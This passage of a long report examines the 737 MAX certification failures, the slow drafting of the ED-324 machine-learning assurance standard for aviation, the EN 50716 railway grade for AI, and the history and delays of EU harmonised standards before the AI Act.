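A regulator can fail without being captured if it lacks staff or a company hides information from it. Both problems explain part of what happened with MCAS. Capture better explains some of the FAA's other decisions. House staff reported that FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own technical experts, including over lightning protection on the 787. The FAA also exempted the MAX from a requirement for a modern crew-alerting system after Boeing argued that installing one would be impractical and expensive. Every other Boeing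 airliner family had such a system, and one might have reduced the pilots' confusion on the MAX. The exemption covered only that product and left the written rule as strict as before.

For the MAX, Boeing chose to follow ARP4754A, the SAE standard for developing aircraft systems, but the joint review found numerous instances in which its process did not meet the standard's objectives. Following this industry-written standard more closely might have exposed the problem with MCAS. House staff argue that the regulatory system must be fundamentally flawed if a compliant aircraft can crash twice in five months, but the review's findings make it doubtful how compliant the MAX was.

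The rules also had faults. The assumption that pilots react in three seconds went back to at least 1968. The FAA had also not adopted changes to its system-safety rule that an advisory group recommended in 2001, so applicants could still use what the team called "geriatric guidance". Neither investigation's account of these faults shows that companies blocked an update, so the faults are better evidence that regulators were slow than that industry had captured them.

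### What restrained industry

The evidence is strongest for the regulator's power to withhold approval. When the authorities approving SACEM, the Paris train control system, demanded a further check, its developers wrote a formal specification. The FAA likewise tightened the conditions for using simulation under DO-178C. Both demands directly changed what developers had to do. On the MAX, the FAA gave up much of its close scrutiny and approved the dangerous design. The international team's view that closer FAA involvement would have helped is an informed judgement about something that did not happen, but it fits the other two cases.

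Public accident investigations clearly led to corrections after the two 737 MAX crashes. In its 2020 review, the FAA responded to recommendations from US and Indonesian accident investigators, an international team and a US government committee. But Indonesia did not publish its final report on the first crash, of a Lion Air flight, until October 2019, seven months after the second. Rushby also credits investigations with improving later standards, which is plausible, though he does not trace particular clauses of DO-178 to particular accidents.

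The evidence that liability restrains companies is weaker. The 737 MAX crashes brought lawsuits around the world, and the prospect of paying damages presumably makes manufacturers more careful. But that prospect did not outweigh the pressure on Boeing to compete with the Airbus A320neo, which was so strong that managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room. The histories of DO-178 and EN 50128 do not link any requirement to fear of lawsuits.

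Rivals on a committee can plausibly stop one another from writing rules that favour their own products, especially when a text needs near-unanimous support, but there is little direct evidence that this made the standards safer. Lax rules make compliance cheaper for every company, so rivals may have no reason to object to them. However, the vote to merge the ground and airborne standards shows that a committee full of companies can favour the stricter option. Rivals cannot check one another in this way during certification, because they do not get to review each other's safety assessments.

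## Machine learning reaches aviation and railway standards, 2019 to 2026

In conventional development, people write a series of documents that leads from a vehicle's requirements to its code, and other people can check each one. With machine learning, engineers still write down what a function must do, and a program still runs on the aircraft or train, but a training process replaces most of the human-written steps in between.

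### What training does to the evidence

Both industries are mostly concerned with neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by stored values called weights, adds the results and passes on the total, usually after a small adjustment. The weights start out more or less random. A training program then runs the network on labelled examples, such as camera images with the runway marked, and changes the weights slightly to bring the output closer to the label. A finished network can have millions of weights, none of which traces to a requirement.

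Engineers use machine learning for tasks whose requirements they could not write in detail. They can require software to mark the edges of a runway, for example, but they cannot specify in pixels what a runway looks like in the rain. DO-178C covers files of settings that change what a program does. A file of weights resembles one, but engineers check such settings against requirements, and nobody can say what value any particular weight should have.

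Test coverage also loses its meaning. The code that runs a network is mostly a short loop of multiplications and additions, which runs in full on every input. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can therefore give 100% coverage. Replacing the trained weights with random numbers would make the network useless, but the same test would still give 100%. Unwanted behaviour in the weights can go unnoticed because it leaves no gap in coverage.

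Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that the outputs of a network left unchanged after training are neither random nor unpredictable, and that similar inputs normally get similar answers. EUROCAE's description of its AI working group, which mentions the "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" of AI systems, is therefore misleading for such networks. The difficulty is that their answers come from correlations in the training data. A reviewer can read a written rule and work out how it will handle an input nobody has tried. Testing a network doesn't give the same assurance, because even a thousand correct answers do not guarantee that the next will be correct.

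### Seven years in committee

In June 2019, SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee, called G-34 at SAE and WG-114 at EUROCAE, to work on the problem. Manufacturers, authorities and universities contribute to it, and the European group's chairs come from Airbus and Thales. According to EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the group's public page, its first task was to publish a statement of concerns within six months. The statement, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), took 22 months.

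In its 61-page document, the committee compared the existing standards for aircraft software, hardware and systems with the way engineers develop machine learning, and concluded that the established methods were not enough on their own. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting, lists the assumptions that no longer hold: that engineers work from knowledge written down as requirements and models, that people design software so that others can understand and audit it, and that source code traces to functional requirements.

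In December 2024, the committee followed with a taxonomy of AI techniques, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024). The committee says it does not intend the document to give guidance, objectives or safety considerations. The taxonomy gave engineers and officials a shared vocabulary, but after five and a half years manufacturers still had nothing to comply with.

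The standard is ED-324, which SAE will publish as ARP6983. SAE's first ballot on the draft closed on 7 April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE opened its own 45-day consultation that August, and *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited non-members to comment as well. In mid-2025, EUROCAE still aimed to publish by the end of that year. The target then moved to June 2026, to the third quarter, and finally to 31 December. In late October 2026 EUROCAE still listed ED-324 as a draft, and there was no sign of publication by early December.

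By then, more than five and a half years had passed since the committee acknowledged in writing that the existing standards did not fit. Authorities must still recognise the text after publication. DO-178C took almost nine years from the experts' meeting to recognition, so this committee is not slow for aviation. But its subject has changed much more in the meantime than DO-178C's did. In 2019 few engineers outside research were working with large language models, and in September 2026 EASA's AI conference included a session on them.

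### From a requirement to a frozen model

Suppose a supplier wants a network that finds the runway in a camera image and outlines it for the crew. Engineers first ask, in the usual way, what would happen if the outline were wrong or missing, and the answer determines the function's design assurance level. They then draw a boundary around the network and the data processing it needs to run. SAE International and EUROCAE call the contents of this boundary a machine-learning constituent, which can include more than one model and which engineers treat as a single entity for assurance. A constituent can contain several pieces of software and hardware or be part of one piece.

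The boundary limits the new objectives to one layer, so the committee has less to rewrite. The standards for aircraft systems and safety assessment still apply above that layer, while below it DO-178C applies to the code and a companion standard applies to the electronics. The committee probably wrote a separate document instead of another supplement to DO-178C because a network can run on specialised hardware and its training data are neither software nor hardware.

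Next, the engineers describe the conditions in which the network has to work, called its operational design domain. For the runway finder, this might mean paved runways, visibility above five kilometres and a distance of up to six kilometres. The engineers have to judge how finely to describe the domain, because a coarse description can hide a condition that nobody collected data for. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a paper from the German aerospace centre DLR, applies one method to a collision-avoidance system and defines a more detailed domain than others had for the same task.

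The data then have to fit the domain. Three kinds of light, five kinds of weather and four runway surfaces make 60 combinations. A collection of 100,000 images may have none of a wet concrete runway at dusk, and a good average score would not reveal the gap. The draft therefore covers the quality, collection and preparation of data. Engineers train the network on one set of images, use a second to compare versions of it during development, and keep a third for the final test. If they tuned the network on the third set, the final test would no longer show how the network handles images it has not seen.

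After training fixes the weights, testers verify the network by running it on the images they kept back and checking whether small disturbances, such as noise in the picture, change its answer. The 3/r rule applies here too. If 3,000 images produce no error, the testers can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about one in 1,000. This holds only if the images are independent and resemble those the camera will capture in service. Frames from the same landing are similar, so 3,000 frames from ten landings are closer to ten independent tests than to 3,000.

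The network installed on an aircraft may differ from the one engineers trained. They train it on powerful computers, then convert it to run on a much smaller one on board, often by rounding the weights. The committee requires a check that this conversion preserves the model's performance. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers can make this check only after they have put the separate pieces of software and hardware together. They describe the whole process as W-shaped. The first V runs from the model's requirements down to training and back up through verification, and the second follows the same pattern for the version on the aircraft.

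EASA calls the resulting evidence "learning assurance". It covers all the planned, systematic work used to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The model must then meet its requirements at a stated level of performance and cope with new and disturbed inputs. Traceability now links the delivered model to its training run and data, because engineers cannot trace an individual weight to a requirement. After a failure, investigators could find, for example, that the data contained no wet runways at dusk, though they might never learn what the network mistook for a runway.

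### Why the first issue stops where it does

Issue 1 covers only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change after training. SAE International and EUROCAE say this restriction limits risk. If a model kept learning in flight, the test results would apply to a version that no longer existed. This is probably also one reason AI received a poor grade in the old railway tables. Labels give testers a right answer to compare with the model's output. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards, so there may be no right answer for each step. The committee has left this technique to issue 2. The restriction probably also excludes large language models, since developers train them in other ways too.

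The draft also covers functions only up to level C, or the corresponding grades for air traffic systems, so a supplier cannot use it for a function that the hazard assessment places at level A or B. The committee presents this limit as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that the committee's members, who include regulators, have not agreed on any guidance for the two highest levels.

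A limit somewhere around level C also has a statistical basis. Evidence for a network relies heavily on measured performance, so the question of how much testing is enough arises again. Level C corresponds to failure conditions that regulators tolerate about once in 100,000 flight hours. By the 3/r rule, confirming that rate takes 300,000 hours without a failure, which 100 simulators could run in about four months. For level B, where the limit is one in 10 million, the same simulators would need 34 years. No rule requires these tests, and a simulator's images may not be realistic enough, but the figures show why test results alone could support a claim at level C and not much above it.

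The draft's level C limit is less restrictive for small aircraft than for airliners. EUROCAE explains, in connection with a different working group, that a catastrophic failure, which calls for level A on an airliner, may require only level C on many general aviation aircraft. The draft therefore appears to allow a supplier to use ED-324 for a network whose failure would destroy a light aircraft, although an authority could refuse.

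Information security and human factors are outside issue 1, apparently because of timing. The committee approved a security subgroup only in July 2025, after the first ballot, and in August the security and human factors subgroups were still planning their work. EUROCAE now expects a report from each by the end of 2026. The omissions matter because an attacker may be able to fool a network with small changes to an image, and because the harm from a wrong outline depends on whether the pilots notice it. On the 737 MAX, Boeing's assumptions about pilots' reactions led it to underestimate a hazard. Supporting information and worked use cases for ED-324 are due in June 2027, so the first users may have to interpret the objectives without them, a problem similar to one that newcomers to DO-178C complained about.

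### What the FAA and EASA want

Both authorities take part in the committee and have reservations about its draft. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA thinks it puts too much weight on how developers build a model and too little on what the finished model does. The FAA wants each applicant to set requirements for measurable properties and show that the deployed system meets them. These properties include the expected error, the statistical confidence in that figure, the effect of small changes in the input, and behaviour inside and outside the operating domain.

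This departs from the old compromise of accepting process evidence in place of a measured failure rate. The FAA is asking for measurements again for networks, probably because a record of careful training is less convincing than code that a reviewer can read. The committee can answer that it already bases requirements on performance. But a convincing case will need both measurements and process records, because testing is limited at the higher levels and good process records cannot show that a network learned the right thing.

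Meanwhile, the FAA is handling machine learning one project at a time, through the same kind of issue papers it used to fill gaps in guidance before DO-178C. Collins Aerospace proposed a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilots, using a small neural network in place of a slower algorithm. A failure of the function would have only slight effects, so it was level D. Collins described the network, its operating domain, the data, the training, and the test results. The FAA agreed to a method of compliance and recorded it in an approved issue paper that covers several kinds of equipment approval.

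The project showed that the existing process can handle a network, though an unusually easy one. Collins could presumably create as many labelled test cases as it liked by running the old algorithm to get the right answer for each input, but nobody has an algorithm that does this for photographs of runways.

EASA worries more about timing. It wants ED-324 to be ready in time to support EASA's rules, and to keep covering both aircraft and air traffic systems. It also expects the text to reflect practice across the industry, based on several use cases. That is hard to do quickly, because companies gain that practice slowly without a standard to work to.

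### EASA's own rules

EASA began publishing guidance before the committee had a draft. Its first concept paper, in 2021, covered systems that assist people. Issue 2 followed in March 2024 and added systems that work alongside them. The papers are not binding, but EASA uses them as the basis for conditions on individual projects. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sorts AI into four levels:

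| AI level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information, with no link to a decision |
| 1 | Helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically while a person oversees it |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

These levels describe how people and the system divide the work. A supplier also needs a design assurance level, which reflects the harm a failure could do. An altitude adviser could be AI level 1 and design assurance level D, but a level 1 system that could mislead pilots during landing might need a much higher assurance level. EASA will not at first accept machine learning in components at assurance level A or B, which matches the limit in the committee's draft. It also does not allow a lower assurance level for a network merely because the network is one small part of a larger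 system.

EASA turned this guidance into a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The AI Act made the proposal necessary because Article 108 amended the EU's basic aviation law so that new aviation rules on AI must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal sets out general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics in systems that assist people or work with them. Issue 1 of ED-324 leaves out human factors. The proposal also refers to the draft of ED-324, so part of EASA's plan depends on an unfinished document.

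The consultation was meant to last three months and closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that, as of September 2026, EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments. A second proposal, which EASA had planned for 2026, will apply the general rules to specific fields of aviation. Until EASA adopts these rules, it can approve a machine-learning product only through special conditions and similar project-by-project agreements. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first such approvals by the end of 2025.

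The guidance is still ahead of the rules. On 3 June 2026 EASA released a proposed third issue of its concept paper, which extends to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (programs that reason with explicit rules) and AI level 3, at which the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). The ED-324 committee does not expect to finish even its gap analysis for reinforcement learning until June 2027. A regulator can explore a technique in guidance without industry's agreement, but a committee writing a consensus standard has to wait until enough companies know how to carry out the checks.

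### The railway grade

European railways already have a published standard that names machine learning: EN 50716, which CENELEC issued in November 2023 to merge its separate signalling and train standards. National bodies had until 30 October 2026 to withdraw conflicting standards. Most of the changes improved the structure, added guidance on modelling and iterative development, and made the rules on programming languages more general. The old row for "artificial intelligence – fault correction" became "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning". Its grades in the table of techniques for software architecture are:

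| Level | Basic integrity | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended |

As in the older tables, the supplier can still use machine learning but has to justify the choice. An assessor must accept an approved combination of techniques if the supplier has applied it correctly, but no approved combination includes machine learning. For any other combination, the assessor "may" accept the supplier's justification.

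The supplier would also have to overcome the committee's own doubts. In an annex, CENELEC describes four problems that it is not confident existing techniques, or those under development, can solve. First, the training data must be complete and accurate enough that an unrepresented situation is unlikely to occur in service. Second, engineers cannot analyse the trained software's structure, so they do not know what their tests have covered. Third, it is hard to confirm that a network has learned the intended function and not something that resembles it. Fourth, a tiny change to a picture can make a network mistake one object for another, because it relies on correlation rather than causation.

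The aviation committee faces the same problems and has only partly solved them in its draft. It asks for evidence on the first three and limits the harm that remaining errors can do. The railway committee took the stricter view that the techniques should come first. Its annex does treat the training algorithm, the untrained model and the platform that runs the finished network as conventional software, so developers can follow EN 50716 for them. CENELEC found no generally recognised good practice for the remaining part, the trained behaviour.

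### A clarification that leaves the grade alone

The wider row caused confusion, and a CENELEC working group is now drafting an amendment. EVS's *EN 50716:2023/prA1:2026* (2026), a notice from the Estonian standards body, describes the amendment as correcting misunderstandings about AI without changing the technical requirements. The "not recommended" rating will therefore stay at every SIL. The group is making only broadly editorial changes, partly because standards for checking AI in safety-critical railway systems are still at an early stage and give it little to refer to. It also hopes that clearer text will encourage developers to try AI where this is safe.

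The main clarification is that the table applies to the architecture of software that performs safety functions, and not strictly to the tools used to produce it. For example, if a supplier uses an AI program to suggest tests for door-control software at SIL 2, the row would not apply under the amendment, because no AI runs on the train. The supplier would not have to justify using a discouraged technique, as a broad reading of the row might suggest, but would still have to follow the ordinary rules for tools. The amendment will also give examples of AI uses with no safety role, for which the table makes no recommendation.

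EASA similarly suggests that an AI tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, and that the required rigour should otherwise rise with the risk. This is sensible in both aviation and rail, because an engineer has time to review and reject a suggested test, but not to check a network's output in the half second before a train brakes.

### Permission within limits and near-refusal

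| | Aviation: draft ED-324 | Railways: EN 50716 |
|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Draft | Published in 2023; clarifying amendment in draft |
| Lower safety grades | Levels C and D: meet the listed objectives | SIL 1 and 2: not recommended |
| Higher safety grades | Levels A and B: outside the document | SIL 3 and 4: not recommended |
| What the supplier must do | Produce specified evidence | Persuade an assessor that the technique is acceptable |

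Aviation and railways treat machine learning more similarly than their documents suggest. Neither industry has a standard way to approve it for the most dangerous functions, and until authorities recognise ED-324, suppliers in both must argue each case. After that, for functions whose failure would do moderate harm, an aviation supplier will know what evidence to collect before it starts, while a railway supplier will still have to propose the evidence itself and may learn only at the end that the assessor disagrees.

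Part of the difference comes from the form of the railway standard. A table of techniques has one grade per row, and this row covers everything from a small frozen network that cleans up a sensor signal to a system that keeps learning in service. The aviation committee could separate these cases because it was writing a whole document on the subject. CENELEC could also separate them by splitting the row and giving frozen, supervised models a better grade at SIL 1 and 2. It would first have to say what evidence an assessor should expect, and the aviation committee has spent more than seven years on that work.

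Committees have good reason to be cautious. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a US government project, describes great potential in uses such as collision avoidance, but also uncertainty about how to certify them with confidence. If committees publish objectives before anyone knows which ones matter, suppliers may install an unsafe network that meets them all, and officials would find it harder to refuse. A committee can raise a poor grade later, but fixing a flawed network across a fleet of trains would be expensive.

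But refusal also has a downside where a network could do something that no present system does. EASA points out that some AI applications allow safety improvements that conventional methods could not achieve. A camera that spots people on the track might be one. A supplier that offers the camera as a safety function that applies the brakes has to justify using a discouraged technique. If the supplier instead offers it as an aid to the driver and claims no safety benefit, the function may count as basic integrity, for which the table does not advise against the technique. Drivers could still come to depend on the camera and watch the track less closely, so their safety would rest partly on a network that nobody had assessed to a safety grade.

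A careful hazard analysis would account for the drivers' reliance on the camera and might give the camera a SIL after all. EASA warns that people may trust such systems too much, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. But the supplier has a reason to assume that drivers are attentive, because the camera may then avoid a SIL. Aviation's limit gives suppliers the same incentive at the boundary between levels B and C. A supplier can reach level C honestly, for instance by adding a conventional monitor that catches dangerous outputs, or it can make optimistic assumptions about the pilots.

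Apparently nobody has counted the machine-learning systems that suppliers have classed as advisory or reclassified to avoid the stricter rules, so the argument rests on incentives and on the precedent of the 737 MAX. Bezzecchi and colleagues have a different concern. They argue that if the FAA and EASA fail to agree on a common process, the duplicated cost would probably keep machine learning out of aircraft altogether. Their employers would bear that cost and so have an interest in avoiding it, but it is real, especially for small suppliers.

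The railway amendment should spare engineers from having to defend AI tools under a row that was not written for them. It will not help a supplier who wants safety approval for the track camera. Its examples of AI without a safety role may also make the driver-aid route look more attractive.

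## European harmonised standards before the AI Act, 1985 to 2024

Most makers of toys, power tools and radios, unlike aviation and railway suppliers, don't need approval from an outside assessor. Since 1985 the EU has relied on standards from private bodies for such products. When it passed the AI Act, it had almost forty years' experience of the delays and disputes this arrangement causes.

### From detailed directives to essential requirements

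In the early European Economic Community, each country had its own product rules, so a machine that was legal in one could be illegal in another. The Community tried to replace these rules with directives that specified products in detail. Governments had to approve each directive unanimously, so one country could delay a directive over a single measurement, and few were adopted.

In May 1985 the member states' ministers adopted the "New Approach". According to the case note *The harmonized standards before the ECJ*, directives would now set only the essential requirements, and standards bodies made up of experts and business representatives would define the technical details. A 1983 directive already allowed the Commission to ask these bodies for a standard within a given time limit (European Commission, 2015). From 1987 ministers could also pass most single-market laws by majority vote,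 so standards account for only part of the faster progress that followed.

The construction products directive of 1988 shows how the New Approach divided work between lawmakers and standards bodies. Lawmakers required that buildings not endanger people, and left details such as the sulphur content of crushed stone to CEN. The directive's preamble stated that the standards "must remain non-mandatory texts" because private bodies draw them up.

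The New Legislative Framework, a 2008 package of laws, kept this division and added common rules on market surveillance and on accrediting the organisations that check products. Regulation 1025/2012, which applied from January 2013, set out how the Commission requests, funds and cites standards. It was meant to speed up their delivery and improve the representation of small firms, consumers and other groups. It also lets a member state or the European Parliament object formally to a standard. About a fifth of CEN and CENELEC's 19,000 standards are harmonised, according to the two bodies' figures cited in Hennessy and Mügge's *European standardization in flux*.

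### A cracked building in Ireland

In 2005 James Elliott Construction put up a building in Ireland with crushed stone from Irish Asphalt under the floors. The building cracked, and repairs cost €1.6 million, according to EU Law Radar's *Case C-613/14, James Elliott Construction*. The Irish High Court found in 2011 that pyrite, a mineral containing sulphur, had caused the damage. Tests on stone taken from the building found more sulphur than was allowed by the Irish version of EN 13242, a harmonised standard.

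On appeal, the Irish Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether it could interpret such a standard. The Irish court also asked whether only the standard's own tests, carried out when the stone was supplied, could prove a breach, and whether a judge had to presume that compliant stone was fit for its purpose.

In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2016), the Court held that a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal "forms part of EU law", so the Court could interpret it. It reasoned that the legal presumption in favour of a product depends on what the standard requires. A private organisation had written the text, but the Commission had initiated, managed and monitored the work.

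The judges limited the standard's effect on the other points. EN 13242 affects whether stone may be sold across the EU, but not what a buyer can demand under a contract, so a manufacturer can meet a harmonised standard and still lose a contract claim. The Irish courts could therefore accept other tests, including later ones, and did not have to presume the stone was fit for use.

Lawyers disagree about how much the judgment changed. The *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* (2024) treats "part of EU law" as a statement only about the Court's power to answer national judges' questions. Van Cleynenbreugel and Demoulin (2017), in *The EP's 'European Standards' Resolution in the wake of James Elliott Construction*, read the judgment as a warning that the Court would also more actively review whether standards are lawful. They report that in July 2017 the European Parliament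 called for more control and accountability.

### Tighter checks and the backlog

The Commission took a cautious approach because it had to be able to defend a standard's contents if citing the standard made it part of EU law. Until the end of 2017, CEN and CENELEC managed the consultants who checked draft standards against the law and the Commission's request. The Commission then moved to its own system, in which the consultants represent the Commission.

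According to DIGITALEUROPE (2021), a trade association for digital companies, a consultant first made a detailed assessment. Ernst & Young, the accounting firm that ran the system, then did a quality check, and the Commission's lawyers and policy staff did their own checks before further administrative steps. A committee whose draft fails can revise it and vote again, remove the standard's link to the law, or abandon the project.

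In 2017 the European Commission's database listed 596 standards that the standards bodies had submitted but the Commission had not cited, according to *Standardisation*, a page on the Commission's regulatory scoreboard. Much of this backlog probably built up before the judgment, which was then less than a year old. The Commission and the standards bodies agreed that the Commission would cite standards with only minor, mostly formal shortcomings if the bodies promised to correct them by an agreed date. The Commission's *Information on actions of the Joint Initiative on Standardisation* (2018) reproduces the plan.

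By December 2021 only seven standards were still waiting for the Commission's decision, two from 2018 and five from 2019. This was real progress, but the figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 596, which included all uncited standards. The later count leaves out any standard the Commission had rejected, even though manufacturers cannot rely on those either.

The checks also depended on a contract that had to be renewed. In March 2022 a participant in a CEN-CENELEC (2022) question session complained that committees had been unable to contact the consultants for several months, and was told that exchanges would resume under the next contract. That contract had a budget of €10.8 million and raised the consultants' capacity from 2,200 to 3,400 working days a year, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The functioning of the HAS system* (2023).

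*A European standardisation system fit for global influence* (DIGITALEUROPE, 2025) blames slow citation on the procedures that followed the James Elliott judgment and on the Commission's handbook for standardisation requests. But the handbook dates from 2015, so the Commission had begun to tighten its control before the judgment. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2025) accepts that the new controls slow the process, and adds that draft standards have recurrent quality problems. Each side has reason to stress the other's part in the delay.

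### How long a harmonised standard takes

The most systematic count appears in the Council of the European Union's *Towards a future-proof EU Standardisation Regulation* (2025), a set of slides on the same evaluation. It gives average times in years:

| Step | Before the 2012 regulation | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Commission adopts its request | 0.8 to 1 | 1.7 |
| Standards bodies accept it | 0.4 | 0.1 |
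| Committee drafts the standard | 2.9 to 5 | 3.1 |
| Standards bodies submit it to the Commission | 5.4 | 0.3 |
| Commission cites it | No figure | 0.9 |
| Total | 9.5 to 11.8 | 6.1 |

The total fell by at least three years, nearly all of it because standards bodies now take about three months to submit a finished standard, down from more than five years. The request, acceptance and drafting took between 4.1 and 6.4 years before the regulation and 4.9 years in 2024, so it isn't clear that this part got any faster. The Commission now takes longer to issue a request. Since the older total leaves out citation, the real improvement may be somewhat larger than the table shows.

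According to CEN-CENELEC's *Unlocking Europe's Prosperity*, a harmonised standard written in Europe took 3.1 years to draft in 2024, compared with 2.6 years for a European standard with no link to EU law. Among standards based on ISO or IEC texts, harmonised standards took 4.4 years and the others 2.7. If the other steps take as long as in the table, a harmonised standard based on an ISO or IEC text takes about 7.4 years in total.

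CEN and CENELEC attribute the difference mainly to the Commission's checks. The checks are probably part of the reason, but the two bodies have an interest in blaming the Commission, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of the checks from the difficulty of the work itself. A committee writing a harmonised standard also has to cover the legal requirements, which may be harder to agree on than an ordinary product specification.

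### Four products whose makers had to wait

A post on the AI Act's delays by Adam Leon Smith, who works on AI standards, lists four earlier cases in which a law took effect before its standards were ready.

The EU adopted new rules for medical devices in 2017. They were due to apply from May 2020, but the EU postponed them by a year because of the pandemic. CEN and CENELEC refused the Commission's first request for standards, and the Commission did not issue a replacement until April 2021. It cited the first few standards that July, two months after the rules took effect. Meanwhile, manufacturers could keep selling devices using standards they could defend as the "state of the art", but without the legal presumption of conformity. For most devices, they had to persuade a notified body that the standards they had chosen were good enough.

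The Commission postponed its cybersecurity requirements for radio equipment by a year because the standards were late. It had adopted the requirements, which cover internet-connected devices, in October 2021, and they were due to apply from August 2024. CEN and CENELEC published the three parts of EN 18031 in August 2024, and the Commission cited them in January 2025, about six months before the new deadline. Before the citation, Smith writes, nearly all manufacturers had to plan for an expensive assessment by a notified body. Some still needed one afterwards because the Commission attached restrictions to the citation. For example, the presumption of conformity does not cover a device that lets its user go without a password.

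Cement had a different problem, an old standard that nobody could replace. The Commission cited the 2011 version of EN 197-1, and by 2025 the standard's revision had been under way for more than a decade. When asked in 2022 why it was so hard to get construction standards cited, CEN-CENELEC replied that the Commission's underlying requests were old and needed revision themselves. CEN published a standard for some lower-carbon cements in 2021, but it lacked harmonised status. The delay therefore burdened producers who were trying to cut emissions, because they had to seek a separate European technical assessment if they wanted a CE mark, the sign that a product may circulate freely in the EU.

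Machinery makers have sometimes needed more time to switch to a new standard. When the current machinery directive took effect in December 2009, they were supposed to stop relying on EN 954-1, an old standard for the safety parts of control systems. Under the replacement, they had to estimate how often those parts would fail. Many were not ready, and the Commission let them use the old standard for two more years. In 2023 the EU adopted a new machinery regulation that applies from January 2027, but the Commission did not request the standards for it until January 2025. This left two years for work that takes three on average, although committees could adapt many existing standards. In the meantime, firms could keep using the standards cited under the directive.

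The delays in these cases had different causes. The Commission was late with requests, the standards bodies refused one request, committees took longer than planned, and industry wasn't always ready. No one appears to have measured how much the delays cost or whether products were less safe as a result. The Commission had trouble collecting even basic cost data for its evaluation.

### The dispute over votes at ETSI

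Besides criticising delays, the Commission objected in its standardisation strategy of February 2022 that some multinationals had more votes in ETSI, the telecommunications institute, than the national bodies that represent a whole country's interests. Companies join ETSI directly, and those with a larger turnover in the field pay more and have more votes. The Commission also wanted to prevent non-European companies from gaining undue influence over standards that support EU law.

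Lawmakers adopted the Commission's proposed amendment to Regulation 1025/2012 in December 2022, and it applied from July 2023. When the Commission requests a standard, only national standards bodies may now decide whether to accept the request, start the projects it needs, and adopt, revise or withdraw the result. Companies can still help draft the standard and argue for their positions. National bodies already voted on ETSI's finished European standards, so the amendment mattered most for the earlier decisions, which determine what gets written. The amendment is probably also why CEN now counts the votes of its members from the European Economic Area separately.

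The European Commission calls this a "minor amendment" on its scoreboard, and it may be right. The strategy described an imbalance in voting power, which is a risk of capture, but did not identify a requirement that companies had voted down or weakened. Companies also supply most of the national bodies' experts, so a firm that lost votes at ETSI could still influence a national position.

### Free access and its price

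Standards bodies earn part of their income by selling standards. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that publishes laws and standards online, and Right to Know, an Irish group, asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, three of them on toys. The Commission refused, citing commercial interests. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled in case C-588/21 P that the Commission should have released them.

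The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people should be able to read the rules that make up EU law. Kanevskaia summarises the ruling in *Is it really all about the money* as holding that harmonised standards form part of EU law and should be freely accessible. The judges did not decide whether copyright can protect such texts. But they used the phrase "part of EU law" in a dispute that did not involve questions from a national court, which makes the narrow reading of James Elliott hard to maintain.

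Readers have to request access to harmonised standards, which they can then view on a reading platform run by a national body or the Commission. By March 2025 the Commission had received about 350 requests covering some 500 standards, according to slides from the Council of the European Union.

The ruling also held up some new harmonised standards, which may matter more to manufacturers than the right it gave citizens to read existing ones. ISO and IEC sell their standards worldwide, and free access in Europe threatens that income. Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) reports in *Common Specifications* that the Commission had received no ISO- or IEC-based standards for citation since March 2024, while the dispute went on in court. CENELEC takes most of its publications from IEC, so this cut off a large source of harmonised standards.

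### Private bodies and public rules

Critics also make a more basic objection, that private organisations should not make public rules. The legal basis for this objection is Meroni, a 1958 judgment in which the Court of Justice held that a European institution may delegate to an outside body only clearly defined executive powers that it can supervise, not broad discretion. Before the James Elliott judgment, Medzmariashvili had already asked, in *Opening the ECJ’s Door to Harmonised European Standards*, whether the delegation to standards bodies was lawful. The judges in James Elliott stressed how closely the Commission supervises the work, which offers an answer to the objection, but they did not rule on it.

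Defenders reply that nobody has to use a harmonised standard. This is legally true for companies, though the alternative is often expensive, as the makers of radio equipment found. Governments have less choice. In 2014 the Court ruled against Germany for imposing extra requirements on construction products that harmonised standards already covered. A government that thinks such a standard is too weak cannot simply add a stricter test. It can object formally, but the European Commission itself calls that procedure too long, cumbersome and inefficient. ECOS's *The use of standards in legislation and policies* (2018), written for environmental groups, therefore reasonably argues that standards have clear legal effects even though they are voluntary.

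Courts do act as a check on standards, but a slow one. The judgment on the stone used in the Irish building came eleven years after construction. The case reached court only because a builder had lost enough money to sue. People who suffer small or hidden harm from a weak standard are less likely to sue.

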